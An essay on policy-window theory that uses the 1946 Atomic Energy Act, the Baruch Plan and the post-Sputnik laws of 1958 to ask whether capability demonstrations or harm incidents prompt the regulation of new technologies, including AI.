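# Do capability demonstrations or harm incidents open policy windows for technology regulation?

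## What a policy window is and how to tell whether an event opened one

A policy window is a short period in which a proposal that could not pass before has a real chance of becoming law. Political scientists use the idea to explain why a legislature may neglect a problem for a decade and then deal with it in a few months. A conspicuous event often comes just before the change. For a new technology, the event may be a demonstration of what the technology can do or an incident in which it causes harm.

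The Soviet Union demonstrated a new capability, without hurting anyone, when it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Within a year, Congress had created NASA, a civilian space agency, and begun funding the teaching of science and foreign languages. Thalidomide was a harm incident. Doctors gave the sleeping pill to pregnant women for nausea, and thousands of their children were born with missing or shortened limbs. Congress passed tougher rules on new drugs less than three months after the story reached the American public in the summer of 1962.

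A technical achievement and a disaster each changed American law within a year. People now disagree about which is the better guide to how governments will come to regulate artificial intelligence. Some who want AI oversight expect nothing to happen until there is a catastrophe. Others think a frightening enough demonstration could prompt regulation first, and sceptics doubt that either kind of shock achieves much.

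### Kingdon's three streams

The idea of the policy window comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who interviewed people working on health care and transportation policy and published his theory in 1984 as *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains his view that spotting problems, comparing solutions and choosing one run as separate streams and can happen in any order. Kingdon rejected the idea that officials take these steps in sequence and end by picking the best solution.

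In the problem stream, issues compete for the attention of officials, who take up only a small fraction of them. An issue can gain attention when a statistic worsens, an existing programme gets bad reports, or a disaster happens. In the policy stream, proposals develop far more slowly, as congressional staff, academics, agency analysts and interest groups circulate drafts and revise them for years. The proposals that survive are mostly those that specialists think would work and can accept in principle, that have a tolerable cost, and that elected politicians might vote for. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of party control, pressure from organised interests and what Kingdon called the national mood, meaning politicians' sense of what the public wants.

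A window is open when, at the same time, people are paying attention to a problem, somebody has a workable proposal, and those in power have a reason to adopt it. Kingdon calls the people who work to bring these conditions together policy entrepreneurs. They may be senators or leaders of campaign groups, and they keep promoting a favourite proposal until they can attach it to a problem. In his words, "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Attention can jump within a day while a serious bill takes years, so the bill usually has to exist before the crisis does. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may only last if policymakers already know of a solution. A proposal that people have drafted and debated before the event can therefore be adopted while the window is open, and it also helps to keep the window open.

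The aftermath of the September 11 attacks is an example. The hijackers got weapons such as box cutters past airport screeners and then got through cockpit doors that did not lock. As one might expect, Congress dealt with screening and doors. But Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, points out that lawmakers also took up a wide range of other ideas about aviation security, from better bomb detectors to tighter controls on airport employees. Specialists had been discussing most of these ideas for years.

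Policy windows close quickly, most of them before anyone has used them. The Commons Library's *Resources assessing and opening policy windows*, a guide for campaigners, lists the usual reasons: the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, a key official leaves, people conclude that nothing will happen, or no single proposal emerges from the competing ones. Cairney's *Punctuated Equilibrium* (2011) describes a related cycle, which the economist Anthony Downs identified in 1972. At first, experts worry about a problem that the public ignores. In the next stage, "alarmed discovery", people believe that a quick fix exists. They then realise what they would have to give up for it, and their interest shifts to something else.

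In Birkland's account, politics after a disaster is partly a contest over time, in which a bill's supporters hurry to pass it while people are alarmed and its opponents stall until the talk turns to costs. After American mass shootings, support for new gun laws can rise by up to 20%, but public interest generally fades within a month, according to the textbook chapter *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*. Advocates who miss the moment must, as Kingdon put it, "bide their time until the next opportunity comes along".

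Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied the same subject by following whole policy areas over several decades. In work published in 1993, they found that policy in most areas hardly changes for long periods and then changes abruptly, a pattern they named punctuated equilibrium. In Cairney's account of their explanation, no government can attend to everything, so it leaves most subjects to small circles of officials and interest groups, who share a view of the problem and keep outsiders away by presenting it as technical or dull. Such a circle holds what Baumgartner and Jones called a policy monopoly. The monopoly breaks when outsiders recast the issue and take it to another institution, where new participants bring new arguments and draw in still more people. American environmental groups, unhappy with the decisions of one branch of the federal government, did this in the 1960s by appealing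 to members of Congress who had not been involved, and Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act in 1969. An event may start such a break or only dramatise one that is already under way, and Cairney warns against equating every abrupt change with a single event.

### Whether a demonstration counts as a focusing event

Kingdon thought that problems often need a push to get policymakers' attention, and he called the push a focusing event. He used the term loosely, for a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a politician's personal experience. One of his examples was the CAT scanner, then a new and expensive way of imaging the body, which became a symbol of how technology was driving up medical costs.

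Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies policymaking after disasters, wanted to define focusing events in a way that let researchers count them. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reproduces his 1997 definition of a potential focusing event. Such an event is sudden, relatively rare, and can be regarded as "harmful or revealing the possibility of future harms". The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular area or community of interest, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. Birkland called these events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand which of them will have any effect.

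Birkland's definition of a focusing event therefore requires harm, either actual or possible in the future. A capability demonstration that people simply admire does not qualify, but one that makes them fear future harm does. Sputnik was a focusing event in this sense for Americans who saw it as proof that a Soviet rocket could reach Ohio, but not for those who saw only a triumph of engineering.

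Researchers who took up Birkland's definition have mostly studied floods, wildfires, hurricanes, earthquakes and threats to aviation. What scholars know about focusing events therefore comes largely from disasters, and it may not apply to capability demonstrations such as satellite launches or chatbot releases.

Suddenness is also hard to use as a test. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 was not a classic focusing event, because experts had expected a pandemic and it built up and dragged on. But they see no clear line between an event and a statistic that worsens quickly. The 2014 Ebola epidemic grew so fast that its effect resembled that of a sudden shock. They also cite research by Kristin O'Donovan (2017) suggesting that one-off events tend not to open windows, and that experience of a problem has to accumulate. Similarly, the transportation experts Kingdon interviewed brought up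 air accidents only in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego and a crash in Chicago within a year of each other. A technology that injures people one at a time, in similar cases, fits this pattern of accumulation better than that of a single shock.

Comparing Sputnik with thalidomide requires a definition of a focusing event without the clause on harm. Here, a focusing event is a sudden, rare, widely noticed event that draws the attention of the public and policymakers to a problem at the same time. A capability demonstration is an event that shows what a technology can do, whether or not anyone gets hurt. A harm incident is one in which a technology visibly harms people, property or rights. A near miss is one that could have caused serious harm but caused little or none.

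Real events do not always fit a single category. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 demonstrated enormous power and killed tens of thousands of people. An AI system that breaks into a hospital's network both harms the hospital and demonstrates a capability. Mixed events like these are poor evidence for either side of the argument, because nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the demonstration from those of the harm. Checking which of the two lawmakers talked about is about the best test available. The label "near miss" is also open to dispute. The nuclear industry, for example, presented the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a partial meltdown in Pennsylvania, as proof that its safety systems had worked.

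### Five outcomes and two further questions

If we say that a policy window was open whenever a law passes, and that it closed too soon whenever one doesn't, no outcome can count against the theory. Cairney and Zahariadis themselves worry about how to turn a flexible metaphor into something testable. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé 2026), a review for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, describes one solution, which Nicole Herweg and colleagues proposed in 2015. They split the window in two. During an agenda window, a problem is matched with a solution, which produces a worked-out proposal. During a decision window, party numbers, vetoes and bargaining determine whether that proposal passes. An event can open an agenda window without opening a decision window.

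A finer scale is more useful for comparing cases as different as a bomb and a chatbot. It has five outcomes:

1. Attention: press coverage, hearings and speeches. DeLeo and colleagues measured it for disease outbreaks by counting *New York Times* stories and entries in the Congressional Record.
2. Proposals: bills, draft regulations or draft treaties, including old ones that someone revives.
3. Voluntary or executive measures: company pledges, guidelines, task forces, and instructions to government agencies that the next president can cancel.
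4. Binding rules: laws, regulations or orders that a government can enforce by penalty.
5. Rules that last: binding rules that survive court challenges, repeal attempts and changes of government.

An event may draw public attention without leading to a matching response from Congress. School shootings in the United States draw enormous attention, and after the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School people blamed guns, video games, lax parenting and underfunded schools. The federal laws that followed were much narrower than the debate. Birkland and Regina Lawrence found that Congress settled on harsher criminal penalties and money for school security, which it had the constitutional power to enact. On AI, Signé cites a 2024 study by Daniel Schiff, who found that public discussion on social media influenced what Congress paid attention to when the discussion was about economics, but not when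 it was about ethics.

The fifth outcome takes a long time to judge. It took decades to learn how well the drug rules of 1962 would hold up, and it is too early to tell for an AI law from 2025 or 2026.

In addition to these outcomes, one can count the days from the event to the first binding rule, though the result depends on the starting date. The American response to thalidomide took about ten months if counted from November 1961, when the German manufacturer withdrew the drug, but most Americans first heard of it in July 1962. The later date better fits Birkland's condition that the public and policymakers learn of the event at the same time.

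It also matters whether the response restricted the technology or promoted it, by funding it or speeding it up. Sputnik and thalidomide both changed the law within a year, but the law after thalidomide made it harder to sell a new drug, while the laws after Sputnik paid for more rockets and engineers. Sputnik mostly led to spending, which complicates its use as proof that a demonstration can bring about regulation.

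### When a law follows an event

An accident may have had little to do with a binding rule that arrives a few months later. Birkland argues that focusing events can break a deadlock or accelerate an existing trend but do not create new policies by themselves.

A broken deadlock is much better evidence that an event opened a policy window than a trend is, because the trend may have begun before the event. Oil-spill legislation had been stuck in Congress for years when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. By contrast, Baumgartner and Jones judged the civilian nuclear option practically dead by 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, which many people believe ended the building of nuclear plants in the United States.

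Hindsight also biases judgments about whether an event opened a window. Birkland concedes that his theory works only in retrospect, because one can judge how much an event mattered only by what happened afterward, and he has allowed two years for this. People who collect famous events tend to pick those followed by laws and overlook accidents that were not, so statistical studies that start from a full list of events are useful. Policy entrepreneurs also have a strong incentive to claim that their bill would have prevented the disaster, whether or not it would have.

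Some signs would be unexpected if the event were irrelevant: a bill that had stalled before the event then advanced, legislators changed their minds without an election in between, or the provisions address what went wrong. If comparable countries where the event drew less attention acted at the same time, that suggests the event mattered less.

The answers can differ. President George W. Bush signed the USA Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks, long before the commission that investigated them reported in 2004 on what had failed. According to Birkland, many if not most of the law's provisions had been on the political right's wish list for years. DeLeo and colleagues caution that a new law after a disaster is no evidence that anyone has learned from it, and the Patriot Act supports their point. Still, it is hard to imagine Congress passing the law that autumn without the attacks,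 which explain its timing far better than its contents.

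## Hiroshima and the control of atomic energy, 1945–1946

The United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki with another on 9 August. Japan announced its surrender six days later. The bombings demonstrated a new capability and also killed a large number of people, most of them civilians. Most Americans at the time saw the bombings as a victory, because they seemed to have ended the war.

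The wording of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which Congress passed within a year of the bombing, gives some idea of whether lawmakers were reacting to the demonstration or to the deaths. In the Act's opening findings, Congress called the bomb's military significance "evident" and said the social effects of civilian atomic energy could not yet be determined. The findings do not mention the people of Hiroshima. Americans were worried about future harm. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how many people expected the next major war to be an atomic one. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the bomb, shocked a public hearing in autumn 1945 by remarking that such a war would mean "only" 40 million American casualties.

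### The May-Johnson bill and the scientists who fought it

The government began preparing legislation before the public knew about the bomb. In May 1945 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, set up a secret panel called the Interim Committee to advise on the weapon and on postwar policy for atomic energy. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the panel's draft law reached President Harry Truman shortly after the fighting stopped. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it on 3 October, 58 days after Hiroshima, and Truman asked Congress to pass it quickly.

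The May-Johnson bill would have put atomic research and production under a nine-member commission with sweeping powers. Groves testified for it, along with Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed much of the country's wartime science. They argued that only government control could prevent misuse of atomic power.

The bill failed, although Kingdon's account of policy windows suggests it should have done well, since the public was paying attention, a draft was ready and the president wanted it. It probably failed because hardly anyone had debated the draft that officials had written. Most of the specialists who would normally have scrutinized it, the scientists of the Manhattan Project, first saw it when Congress did.

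Many of the scientists hated the bill. Researchers at the project's laboratories in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, objected to the secrecy and to the army's continued influence over their work. The historian Jessica Wang, quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe, counted some thirty scientists who went to Washington between October and December 1945 to lobby, give interviews and explain the physics. The Chicago group also recruited a law professor, Edward Levi, to attack the bill, according to the Nuclear Museum. Most rank-and-file scientists opposed the bill, but Bush, Conant and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, supported it.

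The lobbying worked quickly. The House Military Affairs Committee, "flooded with scientists' protests" in the words of TIME's *The Guilty Men*, began to rewrite the bill. By the time the committee sent the bill to the full House, TIME's *Hold That Monster* called it a foregone conclusion that it would not pass in that form. Arthur Vandenberg, a senior Republican, had held it up in the Senate, and Truman withdrew his support.

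Brien McMahon, a first-term Democratic senator from Connecticut, then persuaded the Senate to create a special committee on atomic energy, which he chaired. On 20 December he introduced a rival bill that proposed a full-time commission and gave the military little say. According to Atomic Archive, Groves disliked the military's limited role as much as the bill's security provisions, which he considered weak. The episode fits the pattern Baumgartner and Jones describe, since outsiders had persuaded people to see atomic energy as a science to be governed rather than a weapon to be guarded, and had moved the subject from the military committees to a new one.

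### The spy scandal and the final bill

In his *Letter to Senator McMahon* (1946), dated 1 February, Truman asked Congress to act "with utmost speed" and to make sure that the new commission could carry out any international agreement at once. Later that month, newspapers reported that Soviet spies had been trying to get atomic information in Canada and the United States.

Zaidi and Dafoe write that Groves may have been the confidential source for the stories about the spying, although other historians suspect the FBI or the Justice Department. Groves later played down the spying's importance. The news revived support for military control, and Truman, following public opinion, declined to back a purely civilian system.

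The bill changed within two months. Restricted Data's *Liminal 1946* (2013), a chronology by the historian Alex Wellerstein, records that in April the Senate committee added a Military Liaison Committee and a severe secrecy clause. In June, House members added a requirement that the FBI investigate everyone with access to secret atomic data. The bill's text before and after the scandal is therefore fairly good evidence of the scandal's effect. The scandal strengthened an existing preference for secrecy, which is what Birkland says focusing events usually do. TIME's *All Over Again* reported that the senators had agreed from the start that the country should keep "the secret", even though scientists insisted that there wasn't one, and had argued mainly over whether civilians or soldiers should guard it.

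The Senate passed the bill on 1 June without a recorded vote. On 20 July the House voted 265 to 79 for its own version, which gave the military a seat on the commission. Senators led by Vandenberg refused to accept the seat and, as TIME reported, the House gave way. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied for civilian control, told The Harvard Crimson that the result was "terrible but not as bad as it might have been". Truman signed the bill on 1 August 1946, 360 days after Hiroshima.

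### What the Act imposed

The Act was about as binding as a rule can be. It created an Atomic Energy Commission of five full-time members, whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. The commission took ownership of all fissile material in the country (the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Anyone who already owned such material lost title to it and received compensation. Private citizens could still mine uranium ore, but they needed a licence to sell or export more than small quantities.

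A company could apply for a licence to use atomic energy commercially, but before granting one, the commission had to report to Congress on the likely social, economic and international effects of that use and then wait ninety days. Congress also abolished patents on inventions useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons.

The secrecy clause applied to "restricted data", which meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it to generate power, except what the commission decided could safely be published. Information in these fields was thus secret by default, with no need for an official to classify it. Anyone who disclosed it with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty if the jury recommended it. The same section also called for free interchange of scientific ideas, a remnant of what the scientists had wanted.

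Another provision barred sharing information on industrial uses with other nations until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Together with the secrecy clause, it cut off Britain, which had contributed scientists and research to the Manhattan Project. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed during the war to cooperate on atomic development but had told almost no one. Truman did not know of the agreement when he took office and, Zaidi and Dafoe write, ignored it when he found out. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952.

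None of this limited how many bombs the United States could make. The Act authorised the commission to produce them as long as the president consented at least once a year. The country had about seven at the end of 1946, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. The law restricted private individuals and foreigners, but it also promoted the technology by funding research and making the weapons programme permanent. Even McMahon, the Act's main author, came to find the secrecy excessive. In a 1949 speech that the Federation of American Scientists later republished, he asked, "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" Only the commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew the answer.

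### The plan for international control

While Congress argued over who would run the American programme, the State Department was working on a far more radical proposal for the new United Nations commission on atomic energy, whose creation Stalin had agreed to in December 1945. In January 1946 the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, appointed a committee to work on it, partly to keep atomic diplomacy out of the hands of Congress. The committee was led by his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, who had headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. Oppenheimer taught the others the physics and drafted most of the proposal.

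The Acheson-Lilienthal report, which leaked in March, assumed that inspectors could not reliably catch a government secretly making bombs if it ran its own uranium plants. It therefore proposed that a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, own the world's uranium mines, refineries and other dangerous facilities, and supply countries with fuel for power stations. Any government that opened its own mine would reveal that it was breaking the agreement. The authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no single country would be left with all of them if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

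Part of the plan depended on Oppenheimer's belief that the authority could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope, which would make it useless for bombs but still good for electricity. Other scientists and Groves criticised the idea almost at once, and it never worked.

Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to present an American plan at the UN. Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" for other people's report, and he changed it. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council would be able to veto it. The original report had relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch also left mining and refining largely to private companies, and he put a survey of Soviet uranium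 resources at the start of the process, long before the Americans would give anything up.

Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. Williams (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, quotes the opening: "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a counter-proposal. Under it, countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. The Americans found this unacceptable because only the United States had bombs to destroy. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to block it.

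### Why the talks failed

It is reasonable to blame Stalin for the failure of international control. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, most historians think he would not have accepted it in any form. He committed fully to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and did not want foreign inspectors in his country. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". If that is right, Baruch's changes made little difference to the outcome.

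The Baruch Plan's terms still made a poor offer to the Soviets. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviets could bargain only with American ignorance of their research and their uranium, and that Baruch wanted them to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann also thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rule. Baruch had told the American public that the veto was vital, which made it hard for him to give way. The historian Shane Maddock suggests that the plan was designed as propaganda. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study from the period of the first agreements to limit strategic arms, more kindly called it "an early, serious attempt".

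American officials also thought they had plenty of time. Groves usually said the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. Bush and Conant had estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but Groves controlled the secret information and could tell his critics that they didn't know enough to argue. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

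Inspection seems to have been the hardest obstacle to remove, and better diplomats would have faced it too. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where Soviet facilities were and how weak the country still was. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was overdetermined and that clearer policymaking would probably not have prevented it. The counterfactuals they offer are remote, such as Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945 and a more accommodating successor taking over. They admit that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one. But both countries kept working on bombs throughout the talks, which suggests that neither government expected a deal.

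*You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 essay, dates the closing of the window for a central atomic authority to the Soviet test of 1949. Evidence from Washington suggests that it closed earlier. Truman had lost interest by the middle of 1946, and the Americans then negotiated mainly for propaganda. In Herweg and her colleagues' terms, Hiroshima opened an agenda window for international control, which led to a detailed plan, but a decision window may never have opened.

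### What drove the Act

Of the two efforts, the domestic law was the one that succeeded. Fear of the bomb explains much of the urgency behind it and most of the scientists' influence, but it explains the law's text less well. A Congress that mainly feared the weapon could have limited the number of bombs, or at least asked how many there were. The atomic scientists, who were the most afraid, got the civilian commission they wanted but lost the argument over secrecy.

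The wish to keep a monopoly explains the Act's contents much better, including the restricted data clause, the death penalty and the exclusion of a close ally. The public also supported a monopoly, though its views were confused. In surveys from September 1945, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, but 90% thought other countries would soon build one anyway.

Regardless of fear or monopoly, there had to be a law because the war was over and somebody had to take charge of the Manhattan Project, a wartime army organisation that owned factories, contracts, patents and a few bombs. According to the Truman Library's *Legislative hearings*, Robert Patterson, who succeeded Stimson as Secretary of War, told the House committee that atomic energy was too big for any one agency and that his department wanted to be relieved of it. One section of the Act transfers the project's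 property to the new commission. Britain faced a similar problem and passed its own Atomic Energy Act in November 1946, which gave control to the Minister of Supply.

This need for a new owner is probably the main reason a law passed within the year. The Interim Committee was at work before Hiroshima, so some bill would have existed even if the bomb had never been dropped. But Hiroshima ended the secrecy. Congress could not openly debate a programme that most of its members had never heard of, and the scientists could not campaign against a bill while the army forbade them to discuss their work. Without the publicity, the War Department might well have got something close to the May-Johnson bill.

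### A technology without an industry

In 1946 there was almost no private atomic energy industry to resist control. Zaidi and Dafoe list this among the main differences from AI, which companies mostly develop and sell. Governments had paid for all nuclear technology, its commercial value was unclear, and the Act took very little from anyone. Business did have an interest in patents, and the House and Senate fought over how far to restrict them. Senator Eugene Millikin spoke for ninety minutes in the final negotiations to defend the stricter Senate version. Byron Miller, who helped to write the law, later summarised Millikin's argument that the field had been "developed entirely at taxpayers' expense". Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*, a pro-nuclear blog post that quotes Miller, suggests that Millikin may have been protecting a rival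 source of energy.

Congress began to relax government ownership in 1954, when it rewrote the law to let companies build and run their own reactors under licence. The 1954 Act provides for construction permits, public hearings and judicial review, which are ordinary tools for regulating a business. In 1957 Congress limited what companies would have to pay after a nuclear accident, in order "to encourage the development of the atomic energy industry" (GovInfo). In 1964 it ended compulsory government ownership of fissile material.

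Civilian custody of the weapons also faded. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the military obtained nearly the whole stockpile from Eisenhower's presidency onward, although it still needed the president's authority to use it. Other parts of the Act lasted longer. Restricted data remains a legal category, and the 1954 version of the Act, much amended, still underlies American nuclear regulation. The Atomic Energy Commission survived until 1975, and for its last two decades it was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating the companies that produced it.

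## Sputnik and the response to a rival's success

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union, America's main rival, put the satellite Sputnik into orbit. Unlike the bombing of Hiroshima, the launch hurt nobody. Americans who worried about it mostly worried about the rocket, since one powerful enough to launch a satellite could probably carry a nuclear warhead to an American city.

President Dwight Eisenhower saw little to fear in Sputnik and even some advantage. His administration hoped to fly spy satellites, so it wanted other governments to accept that satellites could cross their borders. Sputnik crossed those borders, and no government protested. According to NASA's history of its own origins, the deputy defence secretary, Donald Quarles, concluded on 8 October that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally". The next day Eisenhower told reporters that the Soviets had "put one small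 ball in the air". Many people thought the remark showed he was out of touch.

### How frightened the public was

Polls from the autumn of 1957 suggest that the American public's reaction to Sputnik was much milder than the panic usually described. NASA's *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*, for example, describes a "Pearl Harbor" effect on public opinion.

A year after Sputnik, the social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed polls on the public's reaction at a meeting in Washington, the minutes of which were published as *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958). Gallup found that only about half of Americans were surprised by the satellite. In a sample from Washington and Chicago, half thought it had damaged American prestige, and 60% expected the United States to make the next great advance. In Minnesota, 65% believed that the United States could launch a satellite within thirty days.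 The Opinion Research Corporation found that 13% thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind the Soviet Union, 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46% thought it was at least level. A reporter in Sheboygan, Wisconsin, found that people mostly grinned and joked about it.

Other evidence points to more concern. American Heritage notes that Gallup soon found that half of Americans believed the Soviets led in missiles and long-range rockets. That may be the same opinion in more alarming words, since 49% in the earlier poll had also said their country was behind, and people can believe this without being frightened. The space historian Roger Launius, quoted in Scientific American, does think people had become worried by December, after an American rocket had failed in public.

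The press was far more excited about Sputnik than its readers were. *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space* describes how, within two days, newspapers were presenting the satellite as proof of Soviet missile superiority. Wilkinson concludes that the media in many ways created the crisis, but he also found real fear, including among prominent people. When Eisenhower's budget director predicted that everyone would forget Sputnik in six months, Perle Mesta, a former American envoy to Luxembourg, replied that "in six months we may all be dead".

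Michael thought that any trauma was in Washington, where politicians had mistaken the volume of news for public opinion. His evidence about what politicians believed is weaker than his evidence about the public. But if he was right, Sputnik shows that a policy window can open without a frightened public, because politicians can misread the national mood and still act on it.

### Johnson's hearings and the Vanguard failure

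Lyndon Johnson, the Senate's Democratic majority leader, began planning an inquiry on the night of the launch, according to one of his aides. The Space Review reports that another adviser, George Reedy, told him this might be a moment when "good politics and statesmanship" were very close together. Johnson chaired the hearings, which opened on 25 November, three weeks after the Soviets launched a second satellite, which weighed half a ton and carried a dog. According to NASA's *60 years ago*, 73 witnesses gave more than 1,300 pages of testimony over six weeks.

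Some of the testimony embarrassed the administration. John Hagen, who ran Vanguard, the American satellite project, said he had asked for a higher priority in 1955 and never received an answer. Quarles testified that the government had not accelerated its rocket programmes since Sputnik because there was no need. Johnson mocked this as a promise that Americans could have adequate defence and "eat their cake too".

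Then, on 6 December, the first attempt to launch an American satellite failed on live television. The Vanguard rocket, carrying a satellite that weighed just over three pounds, rose about a yard, fell back and exploded. Much of the political pressure that people attribute to Sputnik therefore came from a sequence of events that included an American failure. An army rocket put the first American satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit on 31 January 1958.

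Eisenhower made concessions, but fewer than Johnson's account implies. He had spoken publicly of a civilian space agency on 13 November, before the hearings began, and he kept resisting the most expensive ideas. When Republican leaders discussed a Moon shot with him in February, he said he would rather have a good short-range missile, since "we didn't have any enemies on the moon".

Eisenhower had reason to be calm. His science adviser, James Killian, reported in December that American missile development was going well and lagged only because it had started later. The "missile gap" that Johnson's hearings helped to publicise never developed as feared, and by 1963 officials were asking what had happened to it.

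### The agencies and laws of 1958

The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) came first, on 7 February 1958, 126 days after Sputnik. It temporarily housed the government's space projects while Congress and the White House argued about a permanent home. Many members of Congress favoured the Atomic Energy Commission, which knew nothing about space. Killian warned Eisenhower that scientists strongly opposed military control, much as the Manhattan Project's scientists had in 1945. His committee preferred to build on the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a civilian research body more than forty years old.

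Eisenhower agreed, and his budget office drafted a bill. The House and Senate then disagreed about how much power to give a board overseeing space policy. Eisenhower thought the Senate's version would usurp his authority, until Johnson suggested on 7 July that the president chair the board. Eisenhower signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act on 29 July, 298 days after Sputnik. NASA opened on 1 October with 8,240 employees, about 8,000 of them from the old aeronautics committee, and a budget of roughly $340 million, according to NASA's history.

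The National Defense Education Act, which Eisenhower approved on 2 September, is the best evidence that Sputnik opened a window. Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate committee that handled education, described the earlier deadlock in an interview for the Senate Historical Office's *The National Defense Education Act* (1983). For about a decade, the Senate had passed bills to give federal money to schools, and the House had killed them. The US Chamber of Commerce opposed federal aid, and its allies could usually break up a majority by raising race, religion or communism.

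Shortly after Sputnik, McClure wrote to the committee's chairman, Lister Hill, that this was their opportunity. The staff spent several weeks asking scientific societies and language teachers what they needed, and had a bill by January. McClure gave it a title he considered "God-awful" because nobody could attack something called national defence. If an opponent mentioned socialism, supporters could cite the testimony of Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb physicist. In the House, the bill's sponsor, Carl Elliott, focused the debate on whether students should get scholarships or loans. The House voted down scholarships and then passed almost everything else in the bill.

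McClure was proud of his part and may have exaggerated it. Even so, the same House that had blocked school aid in 1957 passed this bill in 1958, with no election in between. The proposal was only partly ready-made, because supporters of federal aid to education, an old cause, had wanted classrooms and higher teacher salaries but got money for science, mathematics and languages. The *National Defense Education Act of 1958* authorised 1,000 graduate fellowships in its first year and 1,500 in each of the next three. The Act provided more than a billion dollars, according to the public broadcaster WVIA (2007).

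The government responded almost entirely by promoting science and technology, and the new laws placed no limits on rockets or satellites. A Senate staff member did get a loyalty oath added to the education bill for professors who took its money, which infuriated universities. The agencies created in response, NASA and ARPA (now called DARPA), still exist.

### The restraint that came ten years later

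The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967. It bans countries from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon, claiming territory in space, or building military bases on the Moon and other celestial bodies. The US Senate approved it 88 to 0, and it came into force that October, ten years after Sputnik.

Governments had no urgent need for rules on space until someone reached it, but that makes Sputnik only a weak cause of those rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Outer Space Treaty* records that the United States proposed international checks on the testing of space objects in early 1957, before Sputnik, and that the Soviet Union, which was about to launch one, refused. Much of the treaty's language came from the 1959 agreement that kept Antarctica free of weapons and territorial claims.

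Sputnik at first encouraged the military use of space. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, describes how Sputnik prompted the physicist Nicholas Christofilos to suggest exploding nuclear bombs above the atmosphere. He expected the earth's magnetic field to trap electrons from the explosions, forming a shell of radiation that could disable incoming missiles. ARPA tried this three times in August and September 1958.

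A much larger American test, Starfish Prime, did more to encourage restraint. On 9 July 1962 a 1.4-megaton bomb exploded about 250 miles above the Pacific and left a band of radiation that endangered satellites. President Kennedy, who had promised to send astronauts to the Moon, asked whether more tests would make the journey impossible. Thirteen months later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Most people welcomed it because it would reduce fallout and slow the arms race, but the book argues that the danger to the space programme also mattered greatly to Kennedy's officials. In October 1963 the UN General Assembly called on all countries to keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit.

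That resolution was not binding. The approach of a Moon landing made a treaty urgent. A Soviet probe landed softly on the Moon early in 1966, and American officials feared that somebody would soon claim territory there. Johnson, by then president, proposed a treaty on 7 May. The two governments submitted drafts on 16 June, and the American negotiator later recalled that they already agreed on about 80% of the content.

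Inspection was a smaller problem than it had been in the atomic talks of 1946. American officials had judged in 1963 that their tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit without anyone entering the Soviet Union. For bases on the Moon, the two sides agreed on visits with advance notice, which neither would need for years.

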